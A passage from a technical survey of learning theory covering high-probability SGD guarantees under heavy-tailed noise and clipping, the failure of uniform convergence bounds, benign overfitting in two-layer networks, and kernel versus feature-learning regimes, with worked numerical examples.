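Selecting a good set of weights takes extra work, because the guarantee applies to an average over the whole run and the true gradients are unknown. Madden and colleagues pick about log(1/δ) random steps and estimate the gradient at each. The number of samples needed for these estimates grows like 1/δ, so the dependence on δ is logarithmic for training but not for selection.

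### Faster rates, and tails beyond sub-Weibull

SGD converges faster under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, ‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − F*) for some μ > 0. The lower bound μ on the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel gives this inequality for the squared loss, as long as the weights stay near their starting point. For sub-Gaussian noise, Madden and colleagues prove that the remaining loss after T steps is at most of order log(1/δ)/T. Their proof uses the moment generating function of ‖eₜ‖², which is sub-exponential if the noise is sub-Gaussian. For heavier noise this function may be infinite, and they leave open whether the fast rate then fails.

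It doesn't. Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, obtain 1/T, up to logarithms and a tail factor, for noise heavier than any sub-Weibull variable. They assume that E exp(log^β(|X|/K + 1)) is at most 2 for some β > 1, which covers lognormal noise. All moments stay finite, and a smaller β allows heavier tails. For a general smooth loss, the price is a factor of

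exp(2 log^(1/β)(T/δ)).

This factor grows more slowly than any power of T/δ but faster than any power of log(T/δ). For β = 2, T = 10⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁶, it is about 37,000, whereas √T is 1,000. With the same β and δ, it falls below √T only after about 10¹¹ steps.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality is a strong assumption. In the network that Tsikouras and colleagues study, no fixed positive μ satisfies it near the solutions that SGD approaches.

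On a fixed training set, the gradient noise at any given weights takes finitely many values, so it is bounded and satisfies every one of these tail conditions with a large enough scale K. Suppose one example in a million has gradient noise of size ρ and the others have almost none. The smallest K is then ρ/13.8^θ. The bounds contain K log(1/δ)^θ, which equals ρ for every θ at δ = 10⁻⁶, so describing the noise as heavy-tailed doesn't improve the bounds at that failure probability. At δ = 0.01, a larger θ makes this term smaller, before counting the constants that grow with θ.

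The sampling scheme also matters. Programs usually shuffle the data and go through all of it before reshuffling, so at fixed weights the gradient errors over one full pass cancel exactly. Yu and Li, in *High Probability Guarantees for Random Reshuffling*, prove a guarantee for this scheme that matches the average-case guarantee up to a logarithmic factor, without extra assumptions about the noise.

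### Finite variance and clipping

If only the variance of the noise is finite, plain SGD cannot have a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ. An example needs just one weight. Take F(w) = w²/2 and step size 1/t. After T steps, w is exactly minus the average of the T errors. Let each error be σ√(T/δ) or −σ√(T/δ), with probability δ/(2T) each, and zero otherwise. Its variance is σ². With probability about δ, exactly one of the T errors is non-zero, and then

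|w| = σ/√(δT).

Chebyshev's inequality gives the same value as an upper bound, so the bound can't be improved here. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the factor 1/√δ is 1,000, compared with √(2 log(2/δ)) ≈ 5.4 for sub-Gaussian noise.

Additional moments soften the effect without removing it. Lou, Zhu and Wu (2022), in *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Noises*, study SGD that returns the average of its weights, under noise with a finite q-th moment for some q > 2. The error is at most of order

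√(log(1/δ)/T) + δ^(−1/q) T^(−(1−1/q)),

and they show that a polynomial dependence on δ is generally unavoidable. It may be invisible in practice. For q = 4, T = 10⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁶, with constants set to 1, the second term is 0.001 and the first 0.004. For q = 2.5 the second term is 0.06.

Clipping fixes this by changing the algorithm. Whenever a gradient is longer than a threshold M, SGD shortens it to length M. Every term is then bounded and Bernstein's inequality applies again. Take T independent numbers X with E X² ≤ v, and cut each off at ±M. Since |X| − M ≤ X²/(4M), clipping shifts the mean by at most v/(4M). Writing s = log(2/δ), Bernstein's inequality for the clipped numbers bounds the total error by

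√(2vs/T) + 4Ms/(3T) + v/(4M).

A larger M increases the second term and reduces the third. With M = √(vT/s), the sum is about 3√(vs/T). For v = 1, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is 26 and the bound is 0.11, whereas the unclipped average can be off by 10 with probability δ. The same calculation works when only the p-th moment is finite, for some p between 1 and 2. The best threshold is then of order (T/s)^(1/p), and the error is of order (s/T)^(1−1/p).

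The clipping threshold has to grow with T, because a fixed one can shift the point where SGD settles. Suppose SGD is estimating the mean of data that equal 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. The loss is ½(w − x)², and its expected value is lowest at w = 0, where the gradients are −1 and 9. Clipped at 2, they average −0.7 instead of zero, and SGD settles near w = 0.78. Symmetric noise around the minimum would cause no such shift. *High-probability Convergence Bounds for Online Nonlinear Stochastic Gradient Descent under Heavy-tailed Noise* (Armacki, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assumes symmetric noise and proves that the squared gradient norm falls like t^(−1/4), up to logarithms, for clipping, for steps that use only the sign of the gradient, and for rounded gradients.

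For non-symmetric noise, Cutkosky and Mehta (2021), in *High-probability bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization with Heavy Tails*, combine clipping with momentum (a running average of past gradients) and steps of fixed length. With a finite p-th moment, the average gradient norm is at most of order

log(T/δ) / T^((p−1)/(3p−2)).

Madden and colleagues conclude that clipping converges more slowly than plain SGD when the noise is light. This is true if one tunes clipping for p < 2. But Cutkosky and Mehta also cover p = 2, where the gradient norm falls like T^(−1/4) and its square like T^(−1/2), the same as for plain SGD up to logarithms.

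Clipping can help even when all moments of the noise are finite. With clipping, Li and Liu no longer need to assume bounded gradients, and their step size no longer depends on Λ. Tong and colleagues get the same advantages for lognormal-type noise, with a clipping threshold that depends on the noise, but their tail factor remains.

### What the measurements show

Whether real training needs clipping depends on how heavy the tails of the gradient noise are, which is hard to measure. Şimşekli and colleagues (2019) fitted α-stable distributions to the gradient noise of fully connected and convolutional image classifiers and found tail indices α below 2. An α-stable distribution is Gaussian at α = 2 and has infinite variance at any smaller α. Madden and colleagues object that the fit assumes an α-stable distribution, and that neither this study nor the later ones building on it showed that the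 variance is infinite.

The objection is serious, because the standard estimator can give a tail index below 2, the Gaussian value, for noise with light tails. The estimator compares single values with sums of K values. For an α-stable variable, the average of log|sum| exceeds the average of log|value| by (log K)/α, and the estimator solves for α. With K = 100, it gives 1.78 for Laplace noise, which is sub-exponential and so has finite variance. It gives 1.48 for purely Gaussian noise when half the weights have ten times the standard deviation of the other half and all weights are pooled into one sample.

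The dispute centres on this kind of pooling. Xie and colleagues (2023) analysed variation across weights and across random batches separately. They found power-law tails across weights but rejected them for the noise from random batches, which SGD theorems are about. Battash and colleagues (2024) fitted a separate index to each weight and again favoured an α-stable model. Tong and colleagues still described the question as open in September 2026.

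Panigrahi and colleagues (2019) tested whether gradient noise is Gaussian and found that it was at a batch size of 4,096, was not at 32, and was only early in training at 256. Bernstein's inequality also predicts that the noise is closer to Gaussian at larger batch sizes. If single-example gradients are sub-exponential with a scale close to their standard deviation, the average over a batch of B examples behaves like a Gaussian out to about √B standard deviations, which is 64 for B = 4,096, 16 for B = 256 and 5.7 for B = 32. The clear departures at 32 suggest that a few examples have gradients much larger than the typical one, which would put the ψ₁ norm far above the standard deviation.

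The type of network may also matter. Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared an image classifier trained on ImageNet with the language model BERT, which is built on attention layers. The length of the noise vector was well concentrated for the classifier but heavy-tailed for BERT. They proposed this as a reason adaptive methods such as Adam do better than SGD on attention models.

SGD can also create heavy tails by itself, as Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2021) showed. Consider a single weight w, a standard Gaussian input x and a label that is independent Gaussian noise ξ. One step on the squared loss gives

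w ← (1 − ηx²)w + ηxξ.

The random factor 1 − ηx² occasionally exceeds 1 in absolute value, and a run of such factors can make w large. In the long run, w has a power-law tail whose index α solves E|1 − ηx²|^α = 1. For α = 2 the equation becomes 1 − 2η + 3η² = 1, so w has infinite variance at η = 2/3, even though the inputs and labels are Gaussian. At η ≈ 0.38 the index is 4, and smaller learning rates give lighter tails. The gradient noise has the same tail index as w. In such a model the tail depends on the learning rate, so a measurement at one learning rate is weak evidence about the tail at another.

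## Networks that fit noisy labels

Most convergence theorems for SGD concern the training loss, which a large network can make small even when the labels are wrong. The test-error bounds for classification dealt with this by holding for every network in a class at once. A bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is 1 or more, since no error rate exceeds 1. Bounds based on the number of weights grow with the size of the network and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, are often vacuous for over-parameterised networks. Norm-based bounds replace the number of weights with quantities such as how far the weights move during training.

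### Norm-based bounds and the sample size

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how such bounds change as the sample grows. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST, using SGD with batch size 1. They stopped training when the correct digit's score exceeded every other score by at least 10 on 99 per cent of the training images.

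The test error fell like n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. Over the same range, the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least like n^0.4, and the product of the layers' operator norms grew like n. Two well-known generalisation bounds, one by Bartlett and colleagues and one by Neyshabur and colleagues, multiply quantities of this kind and divide by √n, and both grew like n^0.68. At these rates, sixteen times as much data would cut the test error by a factor of 3.3 and make the bounds 6.6 times larger.

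Two networks that started from the same weights and trained on separate samples also ended up further apart as n grew, so measuring the distance from a better centre than the initial weights would not help. The labels were all correct, so label noise cannot explain the growth. The bounds improved with larger batches, and hardly anyone trains with a batch size of 1, so the measurement doesn't show that norm-based bounds always grow.

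### A linear classifier and its mirrored training set

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a linear classifier that predicts almost perfectly although every two-sided uniform convergence bound for it is nearly vacuous. Each input has a signal part and a noise part,

x = (2yu, z),

where y = ±1 is the label, u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and z has D independent Gaussian entries with variance 32/D. The classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 that raises y·f(x) on every training example. Its weights are then (2nu, Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ).

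Take n = 100 and D = 1,000,000. On a new input, the signal part contributes 2nu·2yu = 4y to the output. The noise part contributes Σᵢ yᵢ zᵢ·z, which has mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D) = 0.32. An error requires the noise part to deviate by 12.5 standard deviations, so the test error is practically zero. On a training input, the noise part also contains the input's own term yᵢ‖zᵢ‖². A sum of squared Gaussians concentrates around its mean, so this term is very close to 32yᵢ and the output is about 36yᵢ.

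Flipping the sign of the noise in every training input while keeping the labels gives a mirrored set. The classifier's output on each mirrored input is about 4yᵢ − 32yᵢ = −28yᵢ, so it misclassifies every one. Since −z has the same distribution as z, the mirrored set is exactly as likely a sample as the original.

Uniform convergence therefore gives only a nearly vacuous bound. A two-sided bound with failure probability δ has to hold on some collection of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ. For every classifier trained on a set in that collection, it must limit the difference between the test error and the error on any set in the collection. The function class cannot be made smaller, since it contains only classifiers that training returns. If δ is at most 1/4, a random training set and its mirror image each fall outside the collection with probability at most 1/4, so the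 collection contains some set and its mirror image. The classifier trained on that set has an error of 1 on the mirror image and a test error of at most ε, so the bound is at least 1 − ε. The theorem requires D to be at least of order n log(n/δ) and n log(1/ε).

The Rademacher bound shows the same problem in numbers. The weights have length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36, so twice the complexity is

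2 · 6√n · 5.7/(36√n) ≈ 1.9

at every sample size. The direct calculation worked because the new noise vector z is independent of the trained weights. A uniform bound cannot use that independence, because it must also hold for samples constructed from the weights.

The argument applies only to two-sided bounds, because a sample on which the classifier does badly does not contradict a bound that only limits how far the test error exceeds the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques give two-sided bounds, and show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, also become nearly vacuous here. They leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

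### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter's neural-network example has no separate noise coordinates. The inputs lie in 1,000 dimensions, uniformly on a sphere of radius 1 for one class and on a sphere of radius 1.1 for the other. They trained a two-layer ReLU network of width 100,000 with SGD on n examples, with n between about 4,000 and 65,000, and the test error fell like n^(−0.5). They then moved every training point radially to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were 60,000 of them. The new set has the same distribution as a fresh sample, so uniform convergence fails as before, though here they showed the misclassification by experiment and did not prove it. They conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple overall but have many tiny fluctuations near the training data.

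Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, trace the failure on the spheres to something more specific. If a ReLU network has no biases except at the output, its prediction changes linearly along every ray from the origin:

f(αx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0) for α > 0.

Suppose the network fits a training point on the inner sphere exactly, with f(x) = 1. Its prediction at the matching point on the outer sphere is then 1.1 − 0.1f(0), which is correct (negative) only if f(0) exceeds 11. For a training point on the outer sphere, the threshold is 10. The network must therefore learn a large output at the origin, and a small output bias makes this slow. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the tangent kernel has the same weakness, and that a larger output bias or a large enough sample removes it. They doubt that the example matters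 for realistic data, in which an input's direction carries information. Their argument answers the spheres example well, but it does not address the linear example or the MNIST measurements.

### Uniform convergence for a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the linear argument and change what uniform convergence has to cover. Let f be the trained predictor and g a surrogate, a second predictor that may also depend on the training data. With R for test error and R̂ for training error,

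E[R(f) − R̂(f)] = E[R(f) − R(g)] + E[R(g) − R̂(g)] + E[R̂(g) − R̂(f)].

Only the middle term needs a uniform bound, and that bound has to hold over the possible surrogates g rather than the possible trained predictors f. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, g can be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This g has few weights and makes no training errors, and the Gaussian calculation above shows that f and g have almost the same test error.

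Negrea and colleagues construct an example in which the inputs are random strings of bits and the label records whether most bits are 0. The classifier misclassifies the exact opposite of every training string and is right on all other strings. For 1,000 training strings of 101 bits, its test error is below 10⁻²⁷. (They use strings of even length, which allows ties. An odd length avoids them.) The surrogate redraws the first k bits of every training string at random and averages over the results. The bound on the generalisation gap is about 0.014 for k = 20 and 0.000013 for k = 30.

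Their other example is linear regression with more features than examples and noisy labels, where the surrogate is the same regression fitted to noiseless labels. Uniform convergence controls the surrogate, and a direct calculation bounds the extra test error from fitting the noise. A correction to the paper tightened the conditions on the features to those under which Bartlett and colleagues had already proved that the noise does no harm. So uniform convergence can still supply part of the proof, but the proof also needs a suitable surrogate and a different kind of argument to compare f with g.

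### Benign overfitting in a two-layer network

A model overfits benignly if it fits wrong training labels and still predicts almost as well as possible. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved this for a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. Each input is

x = ỹμ + z,

where ỹ = ±1 is the true label with equal chance, μ is a fixed vector, and z has d independent, mean-zero, sub-Gaussian coordinates. An adversary may then flip a share q of the labels and may choose which inputs to target. The output weights are fixed signs divided by √m, and the activation is a smoothed leaky ReLU, whose slope is always between some positive constant and 1. Training uses full gradient descent on the logistic loss. For a large constant C, the theorem assumes

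- n ≥ C log(1/δ) examples,
- dimension d ≥ C max(n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)),
- separation ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ),
- at most a share q ≤ 1/C of wrong labels,

as well as a small step size and even smaller initial weights. The width m can be anything, even 1. After enough steps, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the network reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, and its test error is at most

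q + 2exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

If labels flip at random with probability q, no classifier can have a test error below q. The exponential term is the best possible up to the constant in the exponent. An earlier paper, *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (Chatterji and Long, 2020), has the same condition on the dimension, but its exponent contains ‖μ‖⁴/d without the factor n.

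### Why independent samples are nearly orthogonal

The condition d ≥ n² log(n/δ) comes from inner products between training inputs. For independent z and z′, the inner product z·z′ = Σₖ zₖz′ₖ is a sum of d independent sub-exponential terms. With standard Gaussian coordinates, for which τ = b = √2 in Duchi's notation, Bernstein's inequality gives

P(|z·z′| > t) ≤ 2exp(−½ min(t²/(2d), t/√2)).

For n = 100 there are 4,950 pairs. A union bound with d = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01 keeps every |z·z′| below

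√(4d log(2 · 4,950/δ)) ≈ 7,430.

The squared lengths ‖z‖² are all within 0.9 per cent of 1,000,000 with the same probability. Every pair of the 100 samples is therefore within half a degree of perpendicular. The exponential part of the tail would matter only for t above √2·d, about 190 times the t used here.

Each example interacts with all 99 others, so near-orthogonality of each pair is not quite enough. In the worst case these interactions add up to 99 × 7,430 ≈ 736,000, which is still below the example's squared length. In 100,000 dimensions the worst case would be 233,000, more than twice the squared length. In general, the theorem requires n√(d log(n/δ)) to stay below d.

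A simple linear classifier shows how a model can fit wrong labels in such data without harming its predictions on new inputs. Let w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and ‖μ‖² = 1,000, and suppose 5 of the 100 training labels are wrong. On a new input, each of the 95 correctly labelled examples shifts the output by about 1,000 towards the true label, and each of the 5 wrongly labelled ones shifts it by about 1,000 the other way, for a net shift of about 90,000. The random part of the output has a standard deviation of about 10,400, so an error would take a deviation of nearly nine standard deviations. On a wrongly labelled training example, the other examples shift the output by about 91,000 towards the true label, but the example's own term shifts it by about 1,000,000 towards the wrong label, so the classifier fits the wrong label. The condition d ≥ Cn‖μ‖² ensures that an example's own term dominates in this way.

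### Following the training path

At each step, gradient descent weights example i by 1/(1 + exp(yᵢf(xᵢ))). This weight is large when the network gets the example wrong, so a few wrong labels could dominate training.

Frei and colleagues prove that the weights of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training. The tangent kernel at two inputs is their inner product times a factor between 0 and 1, whatever the network's current weights are. Since the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the network's weight gradients are too, at every step. Training on an example therefore mostly reduces that example's own loss, and larger losses fall faster, which keeps the examples' weights balanced. The correct majority then determines the prediction on new inputs. The average margin on new, correctly labelled inputs, divided by the length of the network's weight vector, is at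 least of order ‖μ‖²√(n/d). The exponential bound follows from this margin and Lipschitz concentration of the output on a random new input.

The proof applies concentration to the initial weights and the training inputs before training starts, and to one fresh input at the end. The steps in between are deterministic inequalities about the single network that gradient descent produces. The proof uses no union bound over possible networks, so a mirrored training set does not invalidate it. In the equal-weight example above, w also misclassifies the mirrored inputs ỹμ − z, so two-sided uniform convergence fails there too, even though the test error is almost exactly the noise rate. The direct approach depends on a detailed model of the data, whereas a uniform bound needs hardly any assumption about the inputs.

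The result does not require the tangent kernel to stay fixed either. One step moves the weights by at least a constant times ‖μ‖ relative to their initial size, and the weights grow without limit as the loss goes to zero.

The constant C is unspecified, but a million dimensions are probably too few for the theorem to apply at n = 100. The proof allows the weights of two examples to differ by a factor of more than 16. Examples with wrong labels must not outweigh those with correct labels even with that difference, so C must be above 16 and the dimension above 1.5 million.

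### How realistic nearly orthogonal data are

With C = 1 and δ = 0.01, the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image are enough for a training set of at most 20 images. The 60,000 images of MNIST would need 56 billion coordinates each instead of their 784. The data sets on which people first noticed harmless overfitting therefore have far too few coordinates to meet this condition.

Counting coordinates even flatters real data, because neighbouring pixels are correlated. If the inputs have covariance eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, the typical cosine between two samples is 1/√R, where

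R = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²

plays the role of the dimension. Suppose 10 directions have variance 1 and the rest of a million have variance 0.0001. Then R is about 1,200, and the samples are only as orthogonal as in 1,200 dimensions.

Linear models can fit noisy labels and still predict well without near-orthogonal data. *The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Chatterji, Long and Bartlett, 2022) studies regression with a two-layer network that has no activation function, trained by gradient flow. With k directions of variance 1 and the rest of variance ε, the excess risk vanishes if εd/n, k/n and n/d all tend to zero, so the dimension must still be much larger than the sample size. For n = 1,000 in the example just given, these ratios are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, although R is far below n². The model learns the signal from the high-variance directions and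 spreads the label noise across the many low-variance ones, where it hardly affects predictions. *When Does ℓ₂-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (2026) describes this spreading of noise as a common theme of results from linear predictors to transformers.

Benign overfitting seems to depend less on light tails than on high dimension. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) proves it for maximum-margin classifiers on data that need not be sub-Gaussian, with and without label noise. Adding a bias term can raise the total input variance required relative to n.

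The n² in the condition may be an artefact of the proof. Chatterji and Long simulated a maximum-margin linear classifier with n = 100, 5 per cent wrong labels and between 100 and 3,000 dimensions, of which 100 carried a weak signal. The training error was always zero. The test error fell as the dimension rose above n and later increased again, as expected when the added coordinates carry no signal. All of these dimensions are far below n² log(n/δ), which is about 92,000.

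Frei and colleagues leave the question open when the sample size n exceeds the dimension. They note that in one dimension, rules that interpolate locally are provably suboptimal. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results for neural networks need a dimension much larger than n, and therefore studies data of fixed dimension.

### Bounds below 1

Results like these explain good prediction under a model of the data, but they do not give a numerical error bound for a particular trained network. Most bounds that do are too large to be useful. *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (Nguwi and Privault, 2026) derives bounds with constants that can be computed before training, but without independent test data they shrink only like n^(−1/(d_in + d_out)), where n is the number of training examples and d_in and d_out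 are the input and output dimensions. For MNIST the exponent is −1/794, so going from one example to 60,000 reduces the bound by only 1.4 per cent. The only bounds below 1 that Nagarajan and Kolter knew of applied to compressed, randomised or otherwise modified networks.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, report a bound below 1 for the trained network itself. They use a path-norm measured from the initial weights,

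P = Σᵣ |aᵣ| ‖wᵣ − wᵣ(0)‖,

which multiplies the distance each neuron moved by the size of its output weight. P is never larger than the product of the total distance and the length of the output weight vector, which earlier bounds used. If the output weights are equal and only one neuron moves, P is smaller by a factor of √m. For inputs of length 1, the bound on the generalisation gap is of order P/√n plus a term for the initial network and a confidence term. The width m enters the complexity of the class only through a logarithm, apart from its effect on the initial outputs. The proof groups neurons by how far they moved and applies a union bound over the groups. A matching lower bound shows that, up to logarithms, the complexity of the class of networks they consider cannot be much smaller.

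Lei and Xie evaluated the bound with all its constants on two tasks with two classes each.

| Task | Training examples | Widths | New bound | Earlier bounds compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 64 to 262,144 | Below 1 at every width | None below 1 in all settings |
| CIFAR-10, airplane or automobile | 10,000 | 64 to 131,072 | Below 1 at every width | None below 1 in all settings |

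The widest MNIST network has more than 200 million weights, so a bound below 1 is an achievement, but the constants are still large. By the complexity theorem, each unit of P can raise the bound by as much as about 0.28 at that width, so the guarantee depends on the neurons moving very little.

The experiment's setup made it likely that the weights would move only a little. The learning rate was 0.001, the classes are easy to tell apart, and training stopped once the training error fell below 10 per cent or after a fixed number of passes through the data. The networks also did not have to fit wrong labels, which would have forced the weights to move further. Lei and Xie used a single sample size for each task, so their results do not show whether the bound shrinks with n as fast as the test error does. The earlier norm-based bounds did not shrink that fast on MNIST.

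## Training that changes the features

Lei and Xie's bound is small only when the neurons hardly move, and most of the convergence theorems above need the same condition. It keeps a proof close to the start, the one moment at which the neurons are independent and concentration is easy. The first gradient step changes the weights of neuron r by

(η/√m) aᵣ Σᵢ (yᵢ − uᵢ) 1{wᵣ·xᵢ ≥ 0} xᵢ.

Each prediction uᵢ depends on every neuron, so the neurons stop being independent once their updates use the predictions. A symmetric initialisation delays this by one step, because every uᵢ starts at zero. If we hold the training data fixed, different pairs of neurons are still independent after the first step. From the second step on, the predictions depend on the updated weights, so the pairs are no longer independent.

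After one step, whether neuron r is on for xᵢ depends on weights that were themselves updated using xᵢ, so the terms of the next gradient are no longer independent across examples. Near-initialisation proofs avoid this problem by counting the neurons that could switch, which depends only on the initial weights. If the weights move a distance comparable to their own length, nearly every neuron could switch and the count gives no useful bound. An ε-net over all md weights has about (C/ε)^(md) points, and at each point the average over n examples deviates too far from its mean with probability of about exp(−cn). The union bound therefore needs more examples than weights. The mirrored training sets show that uniform bounds can also fail for other reasons.

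### Two ways to scale the output

The factor in front of the sum over neurons determines how far the weights move. With 1/√m, each neuron moves by order 1/√m, as in the two-layer proof. With 1/m, a neuron that moves a distance s changes the output by only s/m, so the m neurons must move a distance of order one to change the output by order one.

With the factor 1/m, every weight gradient is √m times smaller, but a learning rate m times larger makes up for this in the predictions. At the start of training, the predictions of both networks therefore follow du/dt = H(0)(y − u), although the weights move √m times faster with the factor 1/m. Terjék and González-Sánchez found the same for deep networks. Their scaling parameter interpolates between the two regimes without changing the initial kernel, so one concentration theorem covers both. They add that convergence proofs need more than this theorem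 once the kernel changes substantially during training.

Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud (2021), in *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit*, describe the 1/√m case as learning a linear predictor on fixed features, and the 1/m case as feature learning. They prove that if every layer after the first has the factor 1/m and there are at least four layers of weights, the infinitely wide network starts at a stationary point. With learning rates that stay constant over time, its output either never changes or explodes. A very large first step fixes this, as does the scaling of Yang and Hu, which uses 1/√m in the middle layers and 1/m only in the last.

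### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

A network that stays near its initialisation predicts with a weighted sum of functions fixed by its random initial weights. So does a random features model, which trains only the output weights. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) worked out what such models can fit when the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. With between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) neurons and unlimited data, random features fit only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most ℓ. The first-layer tangent model reaches degree ℓ + 1 because it has d times as many trainable weights.

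Sample size sets a similar limit at infinite width. With at most d^(ℓ+1−δ) examples, for some small δ > 0, no rotationally invariant kernel method can fit more than a degree-ℓ polynomial. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network with Gaussian weights is rotationally invariant at any depth, so adding layers doesn't help. For the target x₁³ − 3x₁ in 100 dimensions, such a kernel needs on the order of a million examples to do better than predicting zero.

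Trained networks also outperform kernels on a single ReLU neuron σ(w⋆·x) with a unit vector w⋆, though by less than one might expect. Since w⋆·x is nearly a standard Gaussian, the variance of the neuron's output is about 73 per cent linear, 23 per cent quadratic, 2 per cent of degree four and 1.4 per cent of higher degree. A suitable kernel therefore leaves 27 per cent of the variance unexplained with slightly more than d examples, and 3 per cent with slightly more than d². Reaching 1.4 per cent takes more than d⁴ examples, or 100 million at d = 100. Gradient descent on one neuron learns the same target from order d log d examples, where d log d is about 460 at d = 100.

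Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved an exponential separation for the same kind of target. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target neuron has a weight vector of length d³ and a bias of size at most 6d⁴ + 1. If r fixed features with output weights uᵢ reach a mean squared error of 1/50, then

r · maxᵢ |uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴).

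Features chosen without the target in mind, such as deep random networks or kernel functions centred on training points, can approximate every ReLU neuron only if their number or their weights are exponentially large in d. The proof uses a wave-like function of w·x that, for a random direction w, has almost no correlation with any fixed function. This function is a combination of about 6d² ReLU neurons, so features that could approximate all of those neurons could approximate it too.

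The theorem rules out only very accurate approximation. At d = 100, the target's input w⋆·x has a standard deviation of one million, while a mean squared error of 1/50 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.14. The theorem and the results on the sphere do not imply each other. The results on the sphere concern an ordinary neuron and a constant error, but they cover only widths and sample sizes polynomial in d.

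Width can separate the two kinds of training even for quadratic targets. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, took Gaussian inputs, quadratic activations and the target xᵀBx minus its mean, with unlimited data. If g = 1 − m/d is positive and T = (tr B)²/(d‖B‖²_F), the tangent model leaves on average a share

g²(1 − T) + gT

of the target's variance unexplained. Suppose B has d/10 eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and the width is also d/10. The tangent model then leaves 82 per cent. Random features with no preferred direction leave 90 per cent even when the number of neurons per dimension grows without limit. The fully trained network finds the d/10 relevant directions and leaves nothing. Its theorem assumes that B has no negative eigenvalues and that SGD uses each example once with vanishing steps. Once m exceeds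 d, the tangent model fits every quadratic target as well, and only targets of higher degree can separate the two.

### Networks against their kernels on images

On real data the gap depends on the task. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) compared a two-layer network of width 4,096 with its tangent model, random features and the infinite-width kernels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of clothing. All of them reached comparable accuracy on the original images. When the researchers added noise to the high-frequency components of the training and test images, the kernels' accuracy fell rapidly, while the network's fell much less.

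They explain this with an effective dimension. Suppose the target depends on d₀ of the d input directions, and the inputs have r² times as much variance in those directions as in the others. A kernel then behaves as if the dimension were max(d₀, d/r²). For d = 1,000 and d₀ = 10, a kernel needs around a billion examples to learn a cubic target if all directions have equal variance, and around a thousand if r² = 100. Images have most of their variance at low frequencies, where the information about the label also lies, so their effective dimension is low until high-frequency noise raises it.

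Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, cite a larger gap from 2019, when the tangent kernel lost more than 20 per cent in test accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with a deep network trained with SGD and the best regularisation of the time. Some of that gap may come from the regularisation. These image comparisons date from 2019 and 2020, so they are poor evidence about current architectures. The 2022 paper's own experiments use synthetic data, where the target's relevant directions are known.

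### One large step

The simplest way to restore independence is to use new data. After one step on a first sample, the weights are random but independent of a second sample. Given the first sample, the weights are fixed, so every average over the second is again a sum of independent terms. Ji and Telgarsky applied the same idea at every step of one-pass SGD.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, used this split to analyse a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs and a smooth activation, with n, d and m growing in proportion. The output starts near zero, so the first update of neuron r is proportional to

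aᵣ · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ σ′(wᵣ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

The derivative σ′ can be written as its mean μ₁ plus a remainder. The mean contributes μ₁aᵣv to the update of neuron r, where v = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Since v is the same for all neurons, this part of the update matrix has rank one. The remainder varies from neuron to neuron and largely cancels. Its operator norm is at most of order log² n/√n times that of the whole update, except with probability n · exp(−c log² n). The new weight matrix is therefore approximately the random initial matrix plus a large rank-one matrix.

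The vector v points roughly towards β, the direction of the target's linear part. Since n is only a multiple of d, v does not converge to its mean, but its length does concentrate. For n = 4d, m = d and a noise-free target of variance 1, half of it from the linear part, ‖v‖² is close to 1/2 + 1/4 and the squared cosine between v and β is close to 2/3. The step has to be large enough for this direction to stand out from the random matrix. Below a threshold, the top singular vector of the new weights contains no information about β. At twice the threshold, its squared cosine with β is 0.5, compared with about 1/d for a random direction.

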